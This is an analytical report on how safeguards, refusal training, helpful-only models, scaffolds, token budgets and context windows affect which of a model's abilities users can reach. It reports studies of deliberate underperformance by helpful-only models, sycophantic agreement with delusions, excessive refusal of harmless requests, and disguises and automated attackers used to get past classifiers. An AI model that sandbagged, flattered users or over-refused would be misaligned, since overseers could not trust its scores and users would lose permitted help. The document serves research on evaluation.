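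Even comparisons between the two companies' restricted models are only approximate. On CyScenarioBench, one of the security tests in Anthropic's launch comparison, the companies used different tasks.

Google took a different approach with Gemini 4 Carbon, which it announced on 28 October. It first gave the model to selected cybersecurity defenders through a programme called Fairwind, and Carbon was still in limited release on 9 November. Until Google opened Carbon to them, most developers had to use another model, Gemini 4 Argon. The gap they faced was therefore between two different models, rather than between the same model with and without safety classifiers.

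Almost all the direct evidence on classifiers therefore comes from one company. It is strongest for programming, where the gap is small. The evidence for hacking, where the gap is large, relies on the score of Opus 4.8 as a substitute. Outsiders can test Fable, but few can test Mythos. The organisations that Anthropic has vetted could run both on the same tasks, count the fallbacks and publish the results if Anthropic's terms allow it.

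## Helpful-only models and the cost of refusal training

A model can still refuse requests after its classifiers are switched off, because refusal training affects the weights themselves. Mythos 5.1 has the same refusal-trained weights as Fable 5.1, and in Anthropic's tests it refused malicious programming and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic needs different weights to see what the model could do if it almost never refused.

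A helpful-only model has those different weights. It follows instructions but lacks the training to decline harmful ones, so it should accept requests that Mythos would decline even with its classifiers off. In practice, the helpful-only model sometimes refuses too.

### Testing what a model would otherwise decline

A developer who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon learns little from a refusal. The model may lack the knowledge or may be withholding it. The difference matters because an attacker might get past the refusals.

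Testers could try to trick the released model into answering, but the tricks can lower its performance. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but only 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with another, both of the kind that had got past earlier classifiers.

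A helpful-only version avoids this problem. In a test of whether models could run an online influence campaign, the fully trained Opus 5 refused the tasks. Anthropic learned more from the helpful-only version, which was far from able to run a campaign alone. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of concern about manipulation. The company called this result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and uses simulated people as targets.

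Anthropic used a helpful-only version for some tests of Mythos 5.1 and the final weights for others:

| Test | Version tested |
| --- | --- |
| People trying to plan chemical or biological attacks with the model's help | Generally an earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | An earlier helpful-only snapshot for several scores |
| Automated tests of designing and predicting biological sequences | Final Mythos 5.1 |
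| Finding and exploiting security flaws | Final Mythos 5.1, classifiers off |
| Running an influence campaign | Helpful-only version |

Anthropic used the helpful-only snapshot for the weapons tests because refusals tended to lower scores on them. Refusals can't have mattered much in the Firefox test, where the final weights nearly always produced a working exploit. In biology, a few refusals could change the conclusion, because Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one of two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable.

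For a risk assessment, a developer may want the highest plausible figure. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it tested several helpful-only snapshots, several with full safety training, and the release candidate. Some did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomous work, so the company used the best score from any of them. This is a cautious way to judge danger, but no single version necessarily had all those abilities. Subtracting the product's scores from these combined results could therefore overstate the gap between what any one version could do and what the product offers.

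Developers also use helpful-only models to test and train other models. One of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1's safeguards uses a helpful-only model as an automated attacker, with up to 400 calls to get hacking help out of Fable. *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes using helpful-only models to grade answers for a company that wants to train a model on its own safety policy. In the paper's example, the policy permits information that is probably available on the web, but an ordinary model still marks an answer about explosives as harmful.

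### Three costs of refusal training

Refusal training deliberately makes a model decline some tasks it could do. It can also make the model decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and it can damage skills unrelated to safety. Experiments need different tasks to measure each of these effects.

| Cost | Tasks | Comparison | Sign of the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended refusals | Harmful tasks | Released and helpful-only versions | The released version declines tasks that the other completes |
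| Mistaken refusals | Harmless tasks that look harmful | Before and after safety training | More refusals |
| Lost skill | Maths, science, programming | Before and after safety training | More wrong answers |

On harmful tasks, the tester also has to separate refusals from failures. If a model declines a share r of the tasks and succeeds on a share q of those it attempts, its score is

(1 − r) × q

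Suppose a helpful-only version completes 60% of a set of tasks, while the released version declines 80% and completes 12%. The released version attempted 20% of the tasks and succeeded on 60% of those, so refusals can explain the whole difference. If it had completed only 6% of all the tasks, its success rate on attempted tasks would have been 30%, and refusals alone would not explain the difference. The released version might have lost skill, or it might have attempted mostly the harder tasks. Comparing the two versions on only the tasks that both attempted would help distinguish these explanations.

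A similar problem can arise with maths. A model with too much refusal training may decline ordinary problems or cut its reasoning short, so testers need to read the wrong answers as well as count them.

Lost skill is not part of the within-model gap, because the released weights no longer have it. A customer can't recover it with a better prompt or a higher effort setting, and a vetted customer who uses the same weights doesn't get it either.

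### The alignment tax before reasoning models

Researchers have called the loss of skill from safety training an "alignment tax" since at least 2021. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported such losses, and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found them mainly in smaller models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists translation, reading comprehension and general question answering among the skills that declined in later studies.

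Those losses came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of answers. This method teaches a model to refuse, but also to follow instructions and write in a certain style, so the losses can't be attributed to refusal training alone. The models were also much weaker than today's and didn't reason at length before answering. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much refusal training weakens a model in 2026.

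### Reasoning accuracy lost to safety training

Training a model to reason can weaken its earlier safety training, so a developer may add another round of safety training at the end. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Tax* on s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They trained two versions, each with five passes through 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. One version's responses had short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, while the other's had long reasoning about each request.

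| Version | AIME (maths) | GPQA (science) | MATH500 (maths) | Average | Harmful answers |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Plus short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Plus long safety reasoning | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

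Training on short refusals took about ten minutes on eight chips and lowered the model's accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. The model may have learned to think briefly about everything, although accuracy scores alone can't confirm this. Training on long safety reasoning lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the test requests.

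The trade-off was even worse for another model, LIMO-32B. Training it on long safety reasoning cut its science score from 49.5% to 41.4%, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Training on the same long-reasoning data lowered a DeepSeek model's score on the science test by only one point. Another DeepSeek model had written that data, so Huang and colleagues suggested that training on familiar text might do less damage. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a model with seven billion parameters in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Ordinary safety training cut its average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the data. When the model first rewrote the same data in its own words, accuracy fell only to between 42.3% and 48.7%.

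The rewriting helped most with short refusals, where accuracy after training rose from 18.5% to 48.7%. Most of the skill came back, while the share of safe answers on three safety tests fell slightly, from 99.5% to 96.3%.

The exact figures from Xie and colleagues warrant some caution because the tests allowed only 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, which may have cut off a model that reasons at length. Before any safety training, their reasoning model scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, while an ordinary model from the same family scored 57.4%. Some of the measured changes could therefore reflect how much the token limit affected each version.

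### Safety training that preserves the skill

The loss also depends on how much of the model the training can change. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the short-refusal data that had done so much damage, but limited how training could change the weights. A model stores its weights in large tables called matrices. A matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns holds 25 million numbers, and ordinary training can change each of them separately. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original matrix unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller ones. In its simplest form, these are a single column and a single row, so training sets only 10,000 numbers.

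That simplest form made the answers about as safe as full training did across three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Reasoning accuracy stayed close to the original, with some scores dropping slightly and others rising. The method worked less well on a model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that complex skills like reasoning are spread over many directions in the weights, so a narrow change disturbs them less. They didn't test whether the safety training could withstand jailbreaks.

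Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, instead trained on safety and reasoning together. At each step, their method computes one weight change that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change. With only two weights, for example, a safety change of (3, −1) and a reasoning change of (0, 1) push the second weight in opposite directions. The method would reduce the safety change to (3, 0), which still improves safety without working against reasoning.

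Average accuracy on five tests of maths, programming and knowledge barely changed, going from 65.5% to 64.8% in a model with 7 billion parameters and from 73.4% to 73.8% in one with 14 billion. But the smaller model's score on one of the five, the programming test LiveCodeBench, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The largest model in the study, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on a knowledge test.

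These experiments suggest that safety training can severely damage a model's abilities but doesn't have to. Huang and colleagues chose to study a simplified process, with all the safety training at the end. They note that DeepSeek worked on helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together in the last stage of training its R1 model. A company that checks its model's maths scores before release would also notice a 30-point fall. The strongest commercial models are therefore unlikely to have suffered the worst losses, but a company could more easily miss smaller ones like the loss on LiveCodeBench.

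### Mistaken refusals as a trained habit

Users may not be able to use a skill that the model has kept. Sun and colleagues also gave their 7-billion-parameter model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A typical example is a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program.

| Version | Reasoning accuracy | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
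| Original model | 65.5% | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| After safety training | 64.8% | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| With harmless examples added to the training | – | 22.3% | 96.1% |

The safety-trained model could still do the maths, but it refused nearly half of these harmless requests, ten times as many as before. Judged by a maths test alone, the training would have seemed to do almost no harm. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data, so that the model also learned when to answer, more than halved the mistaken refusals, but the model still refused almost five times as many as the original.

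A model can easily refuse fewer requests if it is also less safe. In the same comparison, a version trained with another method, SafeChain, refused 2% of the harmless requests but responded safely to only 59% of the harmful ones.

These requests are meant to provoke mistaken refusals, so the rates are much higher than most users would see. Fable 5 declined almost none of Anthropic's harmless test questions, though those were different and probably easier. A mistaken refusal takes more work to fix in the model than in a classifier, because the developer has to retrain the model. In the meantime, a user may be able to get an answer by rewording the question.

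### What classifiers cost in refusals and compute

Classifiers leave the model's skills intact, but they add refusals and take compute to run. Anthropic measured both effects in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), using classifiers trained from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. On 5,000 real conversations from the company's chat site, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also increased the compute needed to answer by 23.7%.

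Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later compared four designs for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first was their own version of the 2025 system, which checked requests and answers separately. The second used a single classifier that read each answer together with the request. The third used a low-compute classifier to screen everything and passed suspicious cases to a better one. The fourth replaced the low-compute classifier with a probe that reads the main model's activations, as in the system that now guards Fable.

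| Design | Compute, relative to the first | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Separate checks | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for Google's Gemma models, a probe takes about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate model takes about 8 billion. On real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. If the first design added as much compute as the 2025 original, the last one adds less than 1%. This is negligible compared with the effect of the effort setting, which can multiply the compute a task uses several times.

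The improvement in refusals is harder to judge. The newest system refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, down from 0.38% for the older system. Much of that drop may come from differences in how the systems were built and tested, because the researchers' own version of the older system refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% also includes any requests that the classifier was right to block. The figures for weaknesses are uncertain too, since the last three rest on two, five and one discoveries.

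The refusal rate depends heavily on how much the classifier has to block. Fable 5's much broader safeguards at launch triggered in up to 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable to per-request rates, but it shows that a broad classifier can inconvenience users even if it takes little compute to run.

### How helpful-only training changes a model

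A helpful-only model would give a clean measure of the underlying capability if its training changed nothing except refusals. A 2026 study found other changes in five such models: versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two versions of the open Qwen models.

The helpful-only version of Sonnet 4.5 still often declined harmful requests, and the helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes did. Anthropic also saw the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 occasionally refuse or underperform on a small share of biology tasks, but it believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

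Most of the models in the study were also harder to steer. They kept helping with harmful requests even when a system prompt told them to refuse, though they could follow other system prompts. A tester therefore can't assume that a helpful-only model will respond to instructions the way the released model does.

The helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately underperformed much more often than the ordinary version. The researchers gave it simple arithmetic problems, a goal, and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. The ordinary version often recognised the situation as a test and rejected the premise, while the helpful-only version put the goal ahead of accuracy. The other four helpful-only models deliberately underperformed about as often as their ordinary counterparts, or less.

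This may have little effect on published capability scores, since testers don't normally give a model a reason to fail. However, some of the researchers' own helpful-only models occasionally made up a goal when none was assigned, then underperformed. These models had learned a consistent helpful-only character, which reduced most of the other side effects but made deliberate underperformance more common.

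Most of the five models also tended to agree with users who expressed delusions. Too much agreement could make a model a worse research partner, because it may not challenge a bad plan. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 on biological weapons saw a similar weakness when it offered optimistic plans and dismissed real obstacles until someone objected. Anthropic saw some of this in other versions too, but said it might be more pronounced in the helpful-only one. The experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped, and it might have scored higher with the same weights but better judgement.

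General ability seems better preserved. Ko and colleagues built a helpful-only model with eight billion parameters and reported that it refused 71.59% less often than a conventionally trained counterpart, with no loss of general capability. The result comes from only one small model, but it suggests that the main risk is in how a helpful-only model behaves during a test. A developer can check for this by giving the helpful-only and released versions the same harmless biology or programming tasks. If the helpful-only version does worse on tasks that neither refuses, its scores on dangerous tasks are probably too low.

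## Comparisons of tools, scaffolds and teams of agents

Safeguards limit what users can do with a model, but customers can also fall short of its best scores because they lack the tools and scaffolds that add to its abilities. Testers measure this effect by giving the same model the same tasks with different tools and scaffolds, ideally at the same effort setting.

These comparisons rarely isolate one change as well as effort sweeps do. A new scaffold often comes with different tools, and extra agents use extra tokens, so a higher score can have several causes.

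### From a code tool to a team

The simplest addition to a model is a tool for running code. In ReAct, a basic scaffold that many testers use, the model takes one action and uses the result to select the next, until it signals that the task is finished. On a long job, the scaffold can also summarise the earliest steps or let the model keep notes in files.

More elaborate scaffolds run several copies of the same model with different instructions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, developed one called Triframe. Before each action, one copy suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated proposal.

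Copies of a model can also work on different parts of a job at the same time. Anthropic built two such teams for Claude Fable 5.1. In one, five equal agents all see the full task. Each edits its own copy of the code and shares changes through Git, which programmers use to combine their work. An agent can message its teammates or pause until a message arrives. In the other, a lead agent can start any number of helpers and writes their instructions. The helpers see only those instructions, so badly written ones can waste a lot of work.

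### Where tools help

Anthropic tested three models at max effort with and without tools. With tools, the models could run code on an isolated computer and, in all three tests, crop images.

| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Change |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Chartography (specialised charts) | Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | +43.6 |
| | Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | +47.6 |
| | Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | +53.4 |
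| BenchCAD (computer-aided design) | Fable 5.1 | 0.437 | 0.843 | +0.406 |
| | Fable 5 | 0.376 | 0.675 | +0.299 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.366 | 0.821 | +0.455 |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 85.1% | −0.3 |
| | Fable 5 | 82.7% | 87.1% | +4.4 |
| | Opus 5 | 83.4% | 85.5% | +2.1 |

Tools help with the charts and designs because the models can measure an image or check a shape instead of judging by eye. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks based on documents such as dosage tables, contracts and company filings, and scores each answer by the share of the graders' criteria it meets. Even without tools, the model receives the PDF and can evidently read most of what it needs. Its remaining mistakes probably come from overlooking a clause or misjudging what matters, and cropping an image does little to prevent those.

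A model's score without tools poorly predicts its score with them. Opus 5 trails Fable 5.1 by 13 points on the charts without tools, but by only about three with them. On BenchCAD, Opus 5 does slightly worse than Fable 5 without tools and much better with them.

A model's score can also depend on how the software presents a document. OfficeQA Pro tests models on questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Fable 5 scored 57.9% when Databricks, which created the test, gave it the pages as images. Mythos 5, which has the same weights, scored 67.1% when Anthropic gave it extracted text. Other differences between the two set-ups may have contributed, but Anthropic found that every model it tested scored lower when working from the original PDFs.

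If a developer doesn't connect a code tool, Fable 5.1 therefore gets about half its best score on the charts, but its score on the professional documents doesn't drop. Adding the tool requires some programming but no special permission.

### Five agents against one

Anthropic tried both kinds of team on ProgramBench, the test of rebuilding compiled programs. The score is the share of hidden tests the rebuilt program passes. The five-agent team reached an average score of 0.6 across 166 programs in half the time a single agent needed. The lead agent with helpers was faster than the single agent by a smaller margin, but it reached the highest final score of the three.

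Both teams used more tokens than the single agent to reach a given score. Five agents working half as long as one agent use up to 2.5 times as much working time in total, so the customer pays considerably more for the faster result. That could be worthwhile for an urgent repair but not for a job that can run overnight.

Part of the team's higher final score may come from extra tokens rather than teamwork. Each agent in a team could use a million tokens, so the team could use far more in total than an agent working alone in one million-token window. A fairer comparison would let the single agent summarise its progress and continue until it had used as many tokens as the team.

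The times are also estimates, which Anthropic calculated from the number of tokens at a fixed speed, plus the time the tools took, so that busy servers wouldn't affect the comparison. Its safety classifiers were on during the test, and Opus 5 took over for at least one turn in 72% of the runs, but for under 1% of all turns. Anthropic treats the results as a comparison between scaffolds, not as a measure of how good Fable 5.1 is.

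### The same model in different scaffolds

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds and published the hypotheses before collecting data. GAIA's questions require a model to search the web, read files and combine several steps. The first scaffold was ReAct, the second made the model write a plan and then carry it out, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all copies of the same model.

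On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude runs that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as wrong reduces the difference from 28 points to 14.

Two features of the experiment may have made ReAct look worse than it is. ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool. Starace had also switched off reasoning in every model, so a scaffold that asked for a written plan may have prompted planning that the models would normally do on their own. A cleaner comparison used Gemini 3.1 Pro with identical tools. The model scored 86.0% when it planned and then acted, and 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater.

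More structure can also lower scores. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the study, scored 23 points lower on the easier questions when it had to plan first than with its best scaffold. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, found that adding a plan-comparison step often made cheaper models do worse on agent tasks, because they failed to complete the step.

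METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found little difference between scaffolds on long software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in ReAct as in Claude Code, the commercial product. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

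The commercial scaffolds may do better in ordinary use, because their developers designed them for people who check on the work, and METR's tests had no such person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help to a nonexistent user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once realised at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway, with no user to tell it to try again.

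Other tests show larger effects. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The connection to the model can also matter. On tau-bench, a test with a simulated user, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own programming interface and a standard one.

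The choice of scaffold can affect cost even more than score. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both. In the most extreme cases, a scaffold specialised for the test reached the same accuracy as a general one for about a hundredth of the cost. But on GAIA, switching from the general scaffold to the specialised one improved some models and made others worse. The specialised scaffolds may also fit their tests too closely to work as well elsewhere.

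METR's basic scaffolds probably already gave the models most of what they needed for software work. Changing the scaffold matters more when the old one lacks a useful tool, wastes tokens or runs out of resources. Anthropic found that the choice of scaffold affected results less on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has longer time limits and extra memory for some tasks, than on earlier versions.

### Larger token budgets for agents

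Many tests stop an agent after it has used a certain number of tokens, even if it is still making progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured what such tests miss. It ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests, using one simple scaffold and larger token budgets than published tests typically allow.

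| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Increase | Average gain (points) |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 |

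The token budgets grew by very different amounts, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Scores on Terminal-Bench rose only 1.3 points, but with just 1.4 times as many tokens, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. Agents can't test medical advice on a patient the way they can test code by running it.

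The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems. All the tests allowed many submissions and gave credit for the best one. In half of the runs, the software showed the model each submission's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A customer who needs one answer and has no answer key would probably gain less than either figure.

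Larger token budgets have some of their largest effects in hacking tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models' time horizon, at 80% reliability, rises from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, no model completed the whole attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Success rates in AISI's hacking tests followed the familiar logarithmic pattern, rising by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget.

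METR raised Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. This result may differ from AISI's because METR's starting budget, more than three times AISI's lower one, was already past the point where extra tokens help most. The tasks were different too, and AISI finds that newer models benefit more from large budgets.

Customers can spend more on a task than many tests allow. *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR, tests whether models can rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and its version passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Many software tests cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, so they would have recorded a failure.

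The models may have seen some of these open-source programs during training, which could inflate the scores. Even so, a typical budget can be far from the limit. One of the largest runs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, and the leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens per attempt.

### Teams that customers can buy

Some companies sell a team of agents as a ready-made product. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a model with single-agent and multi-agent modes. xAI tested both with its internal tools, so a developer with different tools might get different results.

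xAI published few scores for both modes. On Humanity's Last Exam, it asked the model how confident it was in each answer and compared this with how often it was right. The average error was 0.19 for the single agent and 0.26 for the team, so the team judged its own reliability less well. The card doesn't give both modes' accuracy on any test of ability, which leaves no way to calculate how much a customer gains by choosing the team.

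The company tested dangerous abilities only in single-agent mode, which solved 53% of the challenges in CyBench, a hacking test. If several agents can solve more, the company judged the product's risk using a weaker configuration than the one available to the public.

Outsiders can build much of what Anthropic used in its ProgramBench experiment. The five-agent team needed a command line, Git and a way to send messages, and Claude Code can already start helper agents. Usage limits are a bigger obstacle, because a team uses up an allowance much faster than one agent.

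Training a model inside a particular scaffold might give a company a less visible advantage. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that this could explain why Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, one of the leaderboard's tests. METR's comparison showed no evidence of such an advantage on its own tasks. Customers might struggle to reproduce the results of a model trained inside a scaffold that the company kept private, but nobody outside the companies has measured such a case.

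### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

Such additions greatly improved older models. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. A tool has a gain of 5 if it raises a model's score as much as training with five times the compute would have. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5 on the relevant test, and some were above 20. A scaffold called LATS had a gain above 10 on a programming test, but it made each answer about 80 times as expensive.

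Davidson and colleagues took these estimates from other researchers' published scores and had little confidence in any single one. A gain on one test also didn't mean the model had improved as broadly as it would have with extra training. Several of the techniques required further training, so their gains are not part of the within-model gap.

Some of the older additions to models are no longer needed. In 2023, telling a model to think step by step improved its results on many tests as much as increasing its training compute more than ninefold. Today's reasoning models think step by step without being told to.

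Claude Fable 5's success at Pokémon FireRed is a more recent example. Earlier Claude models struggled with the game even when their scaffolds gave them extra help. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone, without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. It might still have finished faster with that help. In another game, Slay the Spire, Anthropic let models keep notes in files, and this improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

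The difference between the games makes sense. A map makes up for poor vision, so it becomes less useful as vision improves. How useful notes are depends on what the model writes in them and how well it applies them later, so a stronger model can get more from the same files. Large token budgets seem to work like notes, since newer models generally make better use of them.

Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models, and this was true on GAIA's easier questions. The difference between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, again excluding the faulty runs. On the harder questions, the difference was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, so Opus, the strongest model, depended on its scaffold at least as much as Haiku, the weakest.

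## Context windows: demonstrated, sold and usable

A scaffold can choose what the model reads, but the text must fit in the context window, and a single figure for the window's size can be misleading. A laboratory may have shown its model working on 10 million tokens while a customer's plan allows 27,000, and the length at which the model still works well may differ from both. *ATLAS* (2026), a set of tests for long inputs, argues that people often confuse how much text a model accepts with what it can do with that text.

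### Why length is costly

Before a model writes a token, it compares its current position with the tokens that came before. To avoid repeating old calculations, it keeps two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which it uses for the comparison, and a value, which carries the content. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. The memory it needs per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

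The 2 stands for the key and the value. A model processes text in a series of layers, each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and the head size is the length of each list. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. It normally stores each number in 2 bytes, so each token takes

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

The table compares the total with the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, the Nvidia chip that many companies used at the time.

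| Tokens in the conversation | Memory for the cache | H100 chips filled |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 32,768 | 11 GB | 0.13 |
| 128,000 | 42 GB | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 328 GB | 4.1 |
| 10,000,000 | 3,277 GB | 41 |

The cache takes up memory on top of the 140 gigabytes for the weights. All users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. The cache memory for a single million-token conversation could instead serve about 30 people with conversations of 32,768 tokens each.

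Computation also rises, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

Designers can shrink the key-value cache. Llama 3.1 70B already shares each key and value among eight attention heads, which cuts the cache to an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. Storing each number in one byte instead of two would halve it again. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish these details for their best models, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable.

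The companies' prices give some indication of what long inputs cost them. *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)*, from AI Toolbox, reports that OpenAI charges developers double for input above 272,000 tokens and one and a half times its usual price for the output. Anthropic charges its standard price up to a million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so filling Fable 5.2's million-token window costs $8. A follow-up question about the same text would cost about 16 cents in input, because repeated input gets a 98% discount. Under a flat subscription, the company bears these costs, as it does for longer reasoning.

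### Demonstrations in 2024 and 2025

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024 and reported tests on up to 10 million tokens. In one test, the model retrieved a short fact hidden in a very long text more than 99% of the time, even at the full length. Most developers were to get a window of 128,000 tokens, while a small group of testers could use a million. That June, Google opened a two-million-token window to all developers, a fifth of the length it had tested. Google presented the long tests as results for Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, so this looks like a real gap between what the model could do and what Google offered, though only on a task that requires little more than finding a sentence.

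In August 2024, the start-up Magic announced LTM-2-mini, a model with a context window of 100 million tokens, or about 10 million lines of code. Magic calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, which has a conventional design, would need 638 H100s to hold the cache for one user at that length. The formula gives a similar result, about 52 terabytes for that model's 126 layers. Magic said its own design needed only a small fraction of one H100's memory.

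Magic tested whether its model could follow chains of random character strings from one link to the next. A model can't guess the answer from its meaning when the strings are random, but the test also provides little evidence of whether the model could understand 10 million lines of code. Magic did not start selling the model when it announced it, so customers had no product to compare with the demonstration.

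Llama 4 Scout is a better case for measuring the gap, because Meta let people download the weights. Meta advertised a window of 10 million tokens in April 2025, although it had trained the model on inputs of only 256,000 and relied on its design to handle longer ones. Willison noted at launch that the hosting companies Groq and Fireworks capped Scout at 128,000 tokens and Together at 328,000. According to Meta's guide, a server with eight H100s could handle up to 1.4 million. Anyone with enough chips could have gone higher, so price was the main obstacle.

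### What each plan allows

In late 2026, developers can send about a million tokens to the leading models of all three companies, but chat users may get far less. ChatGPT has a smaller context window for instant answers than for reasoning.

| Product | Plan or model | Window in tokens | Share of the developer window | Date in 2026 |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | --- |
| ChatGPT | Free | 27,000 | 3% | 9 September |
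| | Go and Plus, instant | 54,000 | 5% | 9 September |
| | Go and Plus, reasoning | 256,000 | 24% | 9 September |
| | Business, instant | 54,000 | 5% | 13 November |
| | Business, reasoning | 256,000 | 24% | 13 November |
| | Enterprise, instant | 128,000 | 12% | 9 September |
| | Enterprise, reasoning | 256,000 | 24% | 9 September |
| | Pro, instant | 128,000 | 12% | 9 September |
| | Pro, reasoning | 400,000 | 38% | 9 September |
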